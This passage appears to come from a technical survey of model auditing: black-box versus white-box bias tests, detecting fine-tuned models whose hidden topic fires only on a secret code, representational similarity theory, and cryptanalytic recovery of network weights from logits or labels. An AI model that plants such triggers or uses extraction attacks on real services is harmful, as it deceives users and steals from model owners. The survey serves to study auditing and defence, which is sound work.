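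Internal access can still reveal a dependence that a particular black-box test misses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested for gender and racial bias in language models' simulated decisions. The black-box test changed details in the prompt, while the white-box test pushed the model's internal activity along a direction associated with gender or race. For a model that rated loan applicants, changing the stated gender made a difference of less than 1%, while the white-box test gave a sensitivity of 5%. For a legal model that decided whether to convict, the black-box and white-box figures for race were about 2.5% and 20%.

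The white-box figures may be no closer to the truth. The black-box test of the legal model had signalled race through dialect. When Cyberey and colleagues stated the defendant's race outright, the conviction rate changed by 14.7 percentage points in the opposite direction, so a different black-box test did detect a large effect. The white-box result also depended on the method, falling from about 20% to 5% when they derived the direction for race from a different set of texts. Their evidence on gender is stronger, because the black-box measurements moved towards the white-box ones when the prompts contained stronger implicit cues.

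### Comparing a new model with known ones

An auditor may not need to describe a model to answer a specific question about it. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) infer a property of a new model by comparing its answers with those of models for which that property is known.

An auditor can predict whether a new model has a particular property by comparing its answers with those of models already known to have or lack it. The auditor puts the same questions to every model and converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. The auditor then uses these numbers to calculate how far apart the models are and places them on a map, where models that answer alike are close together. An ordinary classifier, trained on the positions of the known models, predicts from the new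 model's position whether it has the property.

Helm and colleagues tested this on three properties, using questions designed to be relevant to each. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on models it had not seen. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Property of the language model | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data included politics | 70% | 80% | 88% |
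| Hidden instruction to favour "time-tested, natural approaches" | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Access to a company's restricted documents | 83% | 99% | 100% |

Auditors often don't know which questions are relevant. If a share ρ of the available questions is irrelevant to the property, the probability that m randomly chosen questions are all irrelevant is ρᵐ. Even if ρ is 70%, this probability is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, for ten questions. However, asking more questions cannot make up for having too few known models. The method also requires the auditor to decide in advance which property to look for and to obtain dozens of models with and without it.

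### Guessing a hidden topic from twenty answers

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor with the more open task of finding out what someone had trained a model to talk about. They fine-tuned copies of five language models so that each copy brought up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. One copy, for example, responded to the code by comparing language models to basketball stars.

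In the black-box test, the researchers asked a copy 20 everyday questions and gave the answers to another language model, which guessed the topic. In a separate step, the guessing model compared its guess with the true topic and scored the match from 1 (almost unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). Each range in the table covers the average scores for the five original models.

| Method | Average score out of 5 |
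|---|---|
| 20 answers, without the code | 1.38–2.12 |
| 20 answers, with the code | 4.62–4.73 |
| Method that uses the changed weights | 4.14–4.82 |

Twenty answers were enough to identify the topic almost perfectly, but only if the questions included the code. When Goel and colleagues let a language model write its own 20 questions and compare the answers with those of the original model, the results were worse than with the fixed list. Raising the limit to 100 questions for one of the models helped very little.

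This is the clearest case here for white-box access, since the weights contain the hidden behaviour even when no question triggers it. But the method that used the weights was narrow. It relied on an add-on trained with 4,660 other fine-tuned copies whose topics the researchers knew, and it was almost useless for a different kind of fine-tuning. A version of the add-on trained to recover the secret code failed in every test.

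### Whether the auditors used ambiguous inputs

None of these researchers chose inputs because the audited model was undecided about them. In the clinical audit, GPT-6 Astra chose its own test patients, and its instructions did not mention borderline cases. Goel and colleagues used a fixed list of everyday questions. Helm and colleagues came closest to using ambiguity on purpose. To detect the hidden instruction about natural approaches, they asked neutrally worded questions, such as what to consider when choosing a multivitamin. These have several reasonable answers, so a hidden preference can affect which one the model gives. Factual questions, such as the square root of 144, were less informative.

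The clinical audit had little need for borderline patients because the tool returned log-odds, and a step of 1.0 in log-odds is as easy to see in a patient with a 95% risk as in one with a 50% risk. If the tool had returned only "high risk" or "low risk", like the classifiers in *Label Forensics*, most patients would have kept the same label on both sides of the step. One patient's label changing at age 70 would be weak evidence of a step, since a gradual increase in risk also crosses 50% at some age. The auditor would have to compare many borderline patients. Those whose log-odds would otherwise have been between −1 and 0 at age 70 would all switch to "high risk" at that age, whereas without the step they would switch at different ages.

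## Do models that answer alike represent the world alike?

A surrogate can match a model's predictions closely while computing them in a completely different way. For example, the formulas that GPT-6 Astra fitted to clinical neural networks contained nothing resembling the networks' layers. Two neural networks that give the same answers can also represent their inputs differently. In the last layer before the answer, their representations are roughly the same if their probabilities match exactly and there are enough categories. If the probabilities are merely close, those representations may differ, and a wide hidden layer can change almost completely without affecting any answer.

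### What identical probabilities determine

Language models and many image classifiers compute their logits with the same kind of final step. The model turns an input x into a list of numbers, f(x), which is its final representation. It also stores a list of the same length, g(y), for each category or token y. The logit for y is f(x)·g(y), the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists.

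The logits alone do not determine the two lists. Suppose that f(x) is (2, 1) and g(y) is (1, 3). The logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Another model might have (4, 0.5) for the input and (0.5, 6) for the category, which gives 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. It doubles the first number in f and halves the second, and does the reverse to g. If it does this for every input and category, all its logits will match the first model's.

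Doubling one coordinate and halving another is an example of an invertible linear map, which stretches, rotates, reflects or skews the whole space uniformly and can be undone by another such map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from an established theorem. If two models of this form give identical probabilities for every input, and a "diversity condition" holds, their final representations can differ only by an invertible linear map, a property called linear identifiability.

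The proof is short. For any category y and a fixed reference category y₀, the softmax formula gives

ln[p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)].

Each category other than y₀ gives one such equation. If the representation has m numbers, m independent equations determine them. Two models with the same probabilities have the same left-hand sides, so solving the equations gives one model's f(x) as a linear function of the other's. That function depends only on the category lists, so it is the same for every input.

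The diversity condition ensures that there are enough independent equations by requiring both the inputs' lists and the differences between the categories' lists to vary in every dimension of the representation. A cat–dog classifier with 512 numbers in its final representation does not meet this condition because it has only one difference, g(dog) − g(cat). Its answers depend on a single direction in the representation, and the other 511 could encode anything. Language models easily meet the condition. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens as its categories and only about a thousand numbers in its final representation.

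When the condition holds, models with matching probabilities have much of the same information in their final representations. If a weighted sum of one model's numbers indicates whether a text is in French, some weighted sum of the other model's numbers does so equally well. But distances and angles can differ. The lists (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but the doubling and halving turn them into (4, 0.5) and (2, 1), which have a similarity of 0.94. An observer therefore cannot use outputs to calculate the cosine distances that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used to measure stretching near a boundary. The theorem also covers only the final representation, although researchers have recovered the weights of every layer in some ReLU networks.

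The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that there is a similar freedom in how a translator interprets the words of an unknown language. A translator hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations to see whether the speaker agrees. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, the answers fit "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because one is never present without the other. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies this problem, called the inscrutability of reference, to black-box models. The paper's example is a classifier that associated "wolf" with snow because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. But a photograph of a wolf on grass could show which of the two the classifier responds to. Quine's problem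 is closer to the freedom that linear identifiability leaves, since no query can detect a linear map that cancels out. Quine also concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to, while a network has definite weights even if its answers do not reveal them.

### Why almost identical probabilities determine less

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the practical question is whether similar probabilities imply similar representations. The answer depends on how one measures the similarity of probabilities. The most common measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single input, the divergence of model B's probabilities from model A's is

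KL = Σ p_A(y) ln[p_A(y) / p_B(y)],

where the sum runs over all categories. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, and its unit is the nat. Each term is multiplied by p_A(y), so a category that A considers very improbable contributes little, even if B's probability for it is many times larger or smaller.

Suppose that two models classify the same clear photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
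|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's probabilities | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Model B's probabilities | 98% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Model A's centred logits | 3.61 | −0.33 | −3.28 |
| Model B's centred logits | 3.61 | −3.28 | −0.33 |

The models agree about the cat but have opposite runners-up. The KL divergence is 0.019 × ln 19 − 0.001 × ln 19, only about 0.053 nats. The disagreement is much clearer in the logits. Centring them, which means subtracting their average, removes the shared constant that the probabilities leave undetermined. The centred logits for dog and rabbit each differ by 2.94, so the straight-line distance between the two sets is √(2.94² + 2.94²), or about 4.2.

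The gap between the two measures has no limit. If both models become more confident, giving cat 99.98% and the other two classes 0.019% and 0.001%, the KL divergence falls to about 0.0005 nats, but the distance between the logits is still 4.2.

Nielsen and colleagues turned this into a proof that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their final representations are far from linearly related. In two dimensions, the categories' lists can be drawn as arrows pointing in different directions, like the hours on a clock, with each input's arrow pointing mostly towards its own category. Suppose the order round the clock is cat, dog, rabbit, horse in model A and cat, rabbit, dog, horse in model B. An invertible linear map can reverse the order, but it cannot swap two neighbours and leave the others in place, so no such map turns A's arrangement into B's.

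Lengthening the category arrows increases all the differences between logits and pushes both models towards complete confidence in the same answers. Their probabilities converge, but their arrangements of inputs do not change. When Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the arrows from 3 to 18 units in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means a linear map connects them perfectly and values close to 0 mean they have almost no linear relation.

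Something similar can happen in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, giving it a final representation of two numbers so that they could plot it. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

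This pair shows that equally good networks can have different representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem. It does not demonstrate the theorem because its KL divergence was about 1.13 nats, some 20 times that of the cat example. Representing ten categories in only two dimensions may also exaggerate the problem, since each cluster in a circle has only two neighbours. With hundreds of dimensions, trucks could be close to automobiles, ships and horses at once.

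Larger networks may also be more alike than the theorem requires. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units on a simple artificial task. Networks with wider layers had more similar representations on average, and that similarity varied less between pairs.

### Closeness in logits

A better measure of closeness does limit how far representations can differ. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the distance between centred logits, like the 4.2 in the cat example, and combine it across inputs by taking the square root of the average squared distance. If d is the result, they prove that the mean canonical correlation is at least

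1 − d² / (mμ),

where m is the number of dimensions in the representation and μ is the variance of the logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the m directions the representation can produce. For example, with ten dimensions and a μ of 2, a logit distance of 1 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.95. A distance of 4 guarantees only 0.2. The guarantee is also weak if the model barely uses one of its dimensions, because μ is then close to zero.

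KL divergence can also provide a guarantee about the logit distance d, but only if no probability is too small. If both models give every category a probability of at least τ, then d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. In the cat example, τ is 0.001 and the KL divergence is 0.053, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 100 for the logit distance, while the true distance is 4.2. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 0.00002 and is usually far lower, so the guarantee is practically useless.

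### Whether a student keeps its teacher's concepts

The choice of measure affects distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Developers commonly train the student to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compared such students with students trained to match the teacher's logits.

The most revealing test used artificial images of 33 kinds of bird, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The researchers trained teachers so that a linear classifier could identify both the kind of bird and the attribute from the final representation. Each student learned only from its teacher's outputs for the kinds of bird. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to each student's representation to see whether it could identify the attribute, which guessing would get right about 3% of the time.

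| Model | Kind of bird correct | Attribute correct | Correlation with teacher's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL students named the birds slightly better than their teachers did, but their representations retained almost none of the linearly readable information about the attributes. The logit students kept most of it, although their training included no attribute labels. Linear identifiability explains how they could keep it. The teacher had 33 categories and only ten dimensions, so its logits nearly determined its final representation, including the parts that encoded crest colour.

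The differences in accuracy were smaller in the other two tests, but the logit students again had higher correlations. On an artificial task with seven categories, the correlation was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students, though all of them were 99.9% accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in a hundred categories, it was 0.52 for the KL students and 0.77 and 0.76 for the two kinds of logit student.

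These experiments compare training methods and do not fully isolate the effect of the measure. On the bird images and the artificial task, the logit students matched their teachers more closely than the KL students did, even when measured by KL divergence. The KL students may therefore have lost the attributes partly because they matched their teachers less well overall. A cleaner test would compare two students with the same KL divergence but different logit distances.

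Matching logits also has a drawback, because the student copies the teacher's scores for very unlikely categories even if those scores are noise. Nielsen and colleagues had not yet tested language models, whose large vocabularies suit the theory best. They note that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in models trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which is closely related to KL divergence. Something else in training may make models' representations more alike than similar probabilities alone would guarantee.

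### Why ambiguous inputs may reveal more

Neither of these papers tested ambiguous inputs, but their theorems suggest a reason such inputs are useful. An experiment would have to confirm this inference.

Suppose the two models from the cat example now classify a blurred photograph. Model A gives 50% to cat, 47.5% to dog and 2.5% to rabbit, while model B gives 50% to cat, 2.5% to dog and 47.5% to rabbit. The distance between the logits is still 4.2, because dog and rabbit still differ by a factor of 19, but the KL divergence is about 1.3 nats, 25 times as large as for the clear photograph. The probabilities for an ambiguous image therefore clearly reveal an internal disagreement that is nearly invisible in those for a clear image.

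The benefit depends on what the service returns. A user who receives exact logits could detect the disagreement from the clear photograph. If the service rounds probabilities to the nearest percent, both models would return 100% cat for the more confident version of the example, and only an ambiguous image would separate them. If the service returns only hard labels, the user could alter the photograph until the label changed from "cat" and see whether it became "dog" or "rabbit".

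An image that could be a cat or a dog reveals little about how a model relates cats to ships, because the model assigns "ship" a tiny probability. A questioner would need ambiguous inputs for many combinations of categories. Even then, the answers could determine the final representation only up to a linear map.

### Hidden layers that change while the answers stay the same

If a hidden layer has more units than the answers require, its representation can vary far more without changing those answers. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can respond to anything without affecting the output. Other units can carry information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the next layer cancels it out.

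Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for all the weights that solve a given task equally well in a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one set of weights and the result by another. When they let the weights drift at random among these solutions, the hidden layer's activity kept changing while the network's outputs for the training items stayed fixed. A linear readout fitted to the original activity soon stopped working. To show how loosely the task constrains hidden activity, they found weights for which the activity for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant.

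Braun and colleagues then did much the same with a nonlinear ReLU network, which had 1,024 hidden units and classified MNIST digits. They altered its hidden activity for 1,024 training images until the activity looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. Preserving labels is easier than preserving the output scores, but they also rearranged the similarities between images in the hidden layer while preserving every output exactly, by methods such as adding duplicate units.

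This freedom is a problem for researchers who compare models by the similarities between their internal responses, because those similarities can differ greatly between two networks that compute the same function. It may also partly explain why Llama 3.1's odd-one-out choices were only a rough guide to its internal activity.

Ordinary training does not produce arbitrary representations like these, however. Before Braun and colleagues altered the MNIST network, its hidden activity reflected the digit categories. They looked for a requirement that would rule out arbitrary representations and found that resistance to noise in the weights did so, while good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs did not.

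A network with one hidden unit shows how noise in the weights favours some solutions over others. Suppose the input is 1 and the output, the product of the incoming weight w₁ and the outgoing weight w₂, has to be 6. If both weights have small random errors of the same typical size, the average squared error in the output is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, but 12 for two weights of about 2.45, so the balanced solution is much more robust. In a full network, favouring small weights and small activity in the same way leaves only solutions in which the training data determine how similar any two items are in the hidden layer.

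Many training methods favour small weights, which could explain why separately trained networks often resemble one another internally more than their outputs require. So an observer who knows how a model was trained may have better grounds for inferring its hidden structure than one who has only its answers.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a visual example of two networks with matching behaviour but different internals. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's outputs across its whole range of inputs. A similar picture can show what each hidden unit does.

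One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would be the parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making many small changes to the weights to reduce the error. The trained network draws a skull that looks the same as the original.

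The Picbreeder network represents the skull's left–right symmetry in its early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are irregular and show no clear symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could make the mouth taller or one eye wink, whereas doing so in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because the network handles the two sides of the skull separately and mixes features that should be independent.

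The two networks give matching answers across the whole picture, so no query about a pixel could tell them apart. They differ in how they behave when someone changes their weights, so two models that give the same answers now might respond very differently to further training.

The evidence comes from a few tiny networks. Besides the skull, Kumar and colleagues analysed two other Picbreeder images and found the same kind of disorder when they trained standard ReLU networks. They attribute the difference mainly to the order of learning, since Picbreeder's users had found symmetrical shapes long before a skull. They leave open whether a network trained on many images, as large models are, would develop a more orderly representation.

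Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is indirect. In all three attempts, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 counted different objects by different mechanisms. Three attempts at one pair of questions cannot establish that, because a single counting mechanism might also make more errors with some words than with others. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but, as they point out, it might have learned to count correctly in more contexts while still using separate mechanisms. Asking for the same operation in unrelated contexts can therefore reveal that a model uses different mechanisms for it, but consistent answers do not rule this out.

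### When similar representations imply similar functions

The opposite inference, from representation to function, is safer under certain conditions. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) count two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and as functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. For any task where the input determines the correct answer, representational similarity implies functional similarity. The reverse does not hold, because two networks might both keep everything needed to tell cats from dogs while only one also keeps the colour of the sofa in the photo.

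This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, who found that the same hidden representation can support different functions, but the two papers use "function" differently. Suppose two networks have identical hidden layers, but one's final layer sorts photographs into cats and dogs, while the other's sorts them into indoor and outdoor scenes. Braun and colleagues would say the networks have different functions because their outputs differ. Almudévar and Ortega would call them functionally similar on both tasks, because an ideal final layer could extract the same answers from either network's hidden layers.

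Almudévar and Ortega tested their argument on 58 image classifiers, comparing 12,459 pairs of layers. They used stitching, which passes the activity of a layer in one network through a small trained adapter and into the later layers of another. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the original, the layer from the first network contains the information that the later layers need. Stitching often worked better in one direction than the other, so they required it to work in both.

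As representational similarity approached its maximum, the probability that stitching would preserve more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 100%. Many pairs with low similarity also kept that much accuracy. The similarity score depended on the adapter, so two layers could look different if the adapter could only rotate the activity, and much more alike if it could apply any linear map and a constant shift. The study covered only image classifiers trained on labels, compared only networks of the same broad type, and included no transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

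Functional similarity also depended on how detailed the answers were. CIFAR-100's 100 categories fall into 20 broader groups, and the same pairs of layers were almost always at least as similar on the broad groups as on the fine categories. Two networks can agree that an image shows a flower even if only one keeps the information that distinguishes a rose from a tulip.

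## Can a network's weights be recovered from its decision boundary?

Researchers have recovered nearly all the weights of some small image classifiers from hard labels alone, even though two networks that classify almost every image alike can differ greatly inside. They traced the shape of the decision boundary, which in a common type of network bends wherever a hidden neuron switches on or off. The attack needs conditions that commercial services rarely offer, and recovering the weights does not reveal what they represent.

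### From four neurons to a hundred thousand weights

In 1991 Eric Baum proved that a network with up to four hidden neurons can be learned from chosen queries in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, explain the idea for networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons each output one of two values. If two inputs get different labels, at least one hidden neuron must change its value somewhere between them, so finding where the label changes also finds where a neuron changes value. In five trials on randomly generated networks with 200 hidden neurons, the method found at least 197 of the neurons each time.

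Baum and Lang also showed that a copy can perform well with most of its neurons missing. They tried to copy a network that computes whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Their method found only 46 of the network's 200 hidden neurons, but the copy was right 99.7% of the time. The missing neurons mattered only for strings with unusually many or few ones, which are rare among random strings.

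In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, Fefferman and Markel studied networks whose neurons use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. They showed that the outputs for all possible inputs determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and all the weights, except for two changes that leave the outputs the same. The neurons within a layer can be reordered, and, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the signs of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can be reversed.

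The theorem excludes some special cases, such as a layer with two identical neurons. Only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so nobody could distinguish weights of 1 and 5 from weights of 3 and 3. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) gives the full proof, which does not provide a practical attack because it assumes perfect knowledge of infinitely many outputs.

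Practical attacks on deeper networks came with ReLU, which replaces negative signals with zero. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the weights like a cipher's secret key, which an attacker tries to work out by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. Using about three million queries, they took under an hour to recover a network of about 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) trained on handwritten digits. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

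That attack needed exact logits, and one step took exponential time. It found the point at which each neuron switches but not the side on which the neuron is active, so the attacker had to guess between two sides for every neuron. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a polynomial-time method for finding the active sides, but the attacker still needs to see the logits.

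### Why the boundary bends

A ReLU network is a function made of flat pieces. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its logits change at a constant rate as the input moves in any one direction. When a neuron switches, the rate changes. The decision boundary is where the top two logits are equal, so it is flat within each piece and usually changes direction where one piece meets the next.

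Suppose a simplified classifier has two inputs, x and y, and one neuron that switches. The neuron's activity is max(x − 2, 0), so it is off until x reaches 2. The logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat" by

y − 1 − max(x − 2, 0).

The boundary is where this equals zero. An observer who sees only labels can fix x and vary y until the label changes:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
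| y at which the label changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The boundary is level until x = 2 and then rises by one for each unit of x. The bend marks exactly where a neuron switches on, which cannot be found from any single label. It does not fully determine the neuron's weights, because a neuron with activity max(2x − 4, 0) and half the outgoing weight would produce the same table.

The attack depends on inputs that are ambiguous to the model. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), which introduced the first such attack using only labels, points out that the decision boundary is the only place where labels reveal a value computed by the network. The score that separates the two categories is zero there.

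With three inputs, the boundary consists of flat sheets that meet along creases. Each crease is a line lying in the plane of inputs at which a particular neuron switches. Many planes contain the same line, so one crease is not enough to determine the plane, but a second crease made by the same neuron elsewhere is. The plane's position gives the neuron's incoming weights, except for their overall scale and sign. Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to images with thousands of pixel values.

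Deeper neurons are harder to recover because the surfaces on which they switch on or off are bent. Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, for almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet one technical condition, a neuron's surface bends exactly where it crosses the surface of a neuron in an earlier layer. When two surfaces cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, the neurons are in the same layer. Attackers recover the first layer, allow for its effects, and then treat the second layer as if it were the first.

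### Recovery from labels alone

The label-only attack of 2024 worked on networks with at most four hidden neurons and took exponential time. Carlini and colleagues then developed a label-only attack that runs in polynomial time. They used the distance between bends in the decision boundary to find the side on which a neuron is active. Later neurons tend to change faster when the neuron is active, so the boundary usually bends again sooner on that side.

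The attack recovered most weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier to at least 18 bits of precision and correctly identified the active side of all 832 hidden neurons. The classifier had 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers.

However, this tested the attack's components, not a complete attack from outside. Carlini and colleagues saved queries by calculating the boundary's direction from the network itself. When attacking each layer, they assumed they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also left out the time needed to work out which bends came from the same neuron, and said that a complete black-box version had yet to be built. Ito and colleagues add that the test of the neurons' active sides used the network's internal activity to detect switches.

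Carlini and colleagues expected the omitted sorting of bends to take weeks without further optimisation. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated that sorting the bends for just the first layer of a network of the same shape would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, on their equipment. Their method recovered that layer in about six hours, except for which side of each neuron is the active one, though they too used internal access to find the bends.

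Carlini and colleagues later added a full black-box demonstration, but on an untrained, artificial network. Ito and colleagues explain that its specially constructed weights made the active sides much easier to find.

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first fully black-box recovery of trained deep networks from labels. They attacked four networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, two trained to classify MNIST digits and two trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. They compared each copy with its original on 100,000 images of random noise.

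| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

These networks have only about 14,000 parameters each. At a thousand queries a second, the attack would take two months with four hidden layers and more than three years with six. Nearly all the queries went into finding bends. Ito and colleagues then worked out the active sides from those bends, without further queries. *Normal Alignment* (2026) presents another improved method for that step.

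Comparing the recovered weights with the true ones gives better evidence than checking whether the two networks agree on noise. Two networks that give most noise images the same label would often agree even if their boundaries differed, and in Borji and Lin's experiment, a digit classifier labelled 91.5% of noise images "8". Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron that was active for more than 1% of random inputs. After they scaled each hidden neuron's incoming weights to a length of 1, every recovered set was within 0.00001 of the true one.

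### Neurons that almost never switch

The bend argument works only for neurons that switch on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that this seriously limits the argument in deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks on digits and clothing images and measured how often each neuron was on. In deeper layers, some neurons were almost always on or almost always off, and the probability of seeing the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth.

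The attack looks for bends between inputs with different labels, so it is most likely to find a neuron that is on for one input and off for the other. If a neuron is off for one random input in a million, its state differs in only about one pair of inputs in 500,000. If the rarest such difference became ten times rarer with each layer, it would take about 50 billion pairs to find one five layers later. In the trained networks, the number of bends that Ito and colleagues found for each neuron was roughly proportional to the probability that its state would differ between two random inputs.

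The copy can leave out a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing. A neuron that is always on affects every answer but never causes a bend, so no number of queries can locate its switching point. If the attacker ignores it, the errors carry over into later layers and can make the attack fail. Carlini and colleagues had regarded such neurons as rare, so their claim of polynomial time depends on how often every neuron switches.

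Ito and colleagues propose a partial solution. ReLU never changes the signal of a neuron that is always on, so the neuron passes a weighted sum of its inputs to the next layer. An attacker can recover the combined effect of its incoming and outgoing weights from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. The attacker's copy then gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays on, but its weights may differ from the original's.

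None of the four networks later recovered from labels contained an always-active neuron. Those networks were also much shallower than the 20-layer ones, so their recovery does not show that the attack would work on deeper networks.

### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

All the networks described so far are fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives signals from the whole previous layer. Image classifiers more often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image. Many also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest signal in each small group. With max pooling, the boundary can bend where a different signal becomes the largest in its group, even if no neuron switches on or off.

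Chen and colleagues carried out the first label-only attack on networks with max pooling. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small, early convolutional network, in about 13 hours with two billion queries. It helped that a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so bends in the decision boundary caused by neurons at different positions all provide information about the same few weights.

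Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for convolutional layers. Neurons in these layers have non-zero weights only for a small patch of the image, so the size of the patch gives the size of the filter, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives how far the filter moves at each step. Using either logits or labels, Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries. They describe the same problem for fully connected networks as already solved.

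### How deployed language models differ

A language model is a much harder target than the networks in these experiments.

| | Networks in the experiments | Typical language model service |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Known in most studies | Often secret |
| Inputs | Any numbers the attacker chooses | Text, which changes by whole tokens |
| Calculations | ReLU, which gives flat pieces | Softmax and other smooth functions |
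| Precision | Usually 64 binary digits per number | Usually 16 or fewer |
| Size | About 14,000 parameters in Ito and colleagues' black-box tests | Billions of parameters |

The restriction to text may be the hardest to get around, because an attacker has to follow the boundary in tiny steps to find a bend, and text does not allow them. Even an image service may prevent such small steps, because ordinary image files allow only 256 brightness levels per colour. These attackers could set a pixel to any number, including a negative one.

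Smooth activation functions cause a different problem because they leave no exact corner to find. If the neuron in the two-input example switched on gradually, the boundary would curve near x = 2. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov said that their attack would fail on any network not made of flat pieces. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have since adapted logit-based attacks to some other activation functions. Fefferman's theorem also applies to a smooth activation function, so a network's outputs may still determine its weights even if it has no bends, although the weights are then much harder to find.

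Model size adds to these difficulties. The smallest language model in Cacioli's study of number representations has 3.8 billion parameters, about 270,000 times as many as in the networks that Ito and colleagues recovered with up to 106 billion queries.

### How recovery fits with different internals

Braun and colleagues made a network's hidden activity look like two elephants without changing its labels for the training images. This is compatible with recovering hidden weights from labels, because they had to preserve the labels for only 1,024 images. An attacker can query the network on any input, including noise, which networks that label ordinary images identically often label differently.

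Braun and colleagues also rearranged hidden activity without changing any outputs, using methods such as duplicating neurons. Fefferman's theorem excludes duplicate neurons because they allow networks with different weights to produce the same outputs. In a ReLU network, two identical neurons would bend the boundary in the same place, so a copy of the network could replace them with one. Carlini and colleagues say that their attack cannot find the weights of a neuron that has no effect on the boundary.

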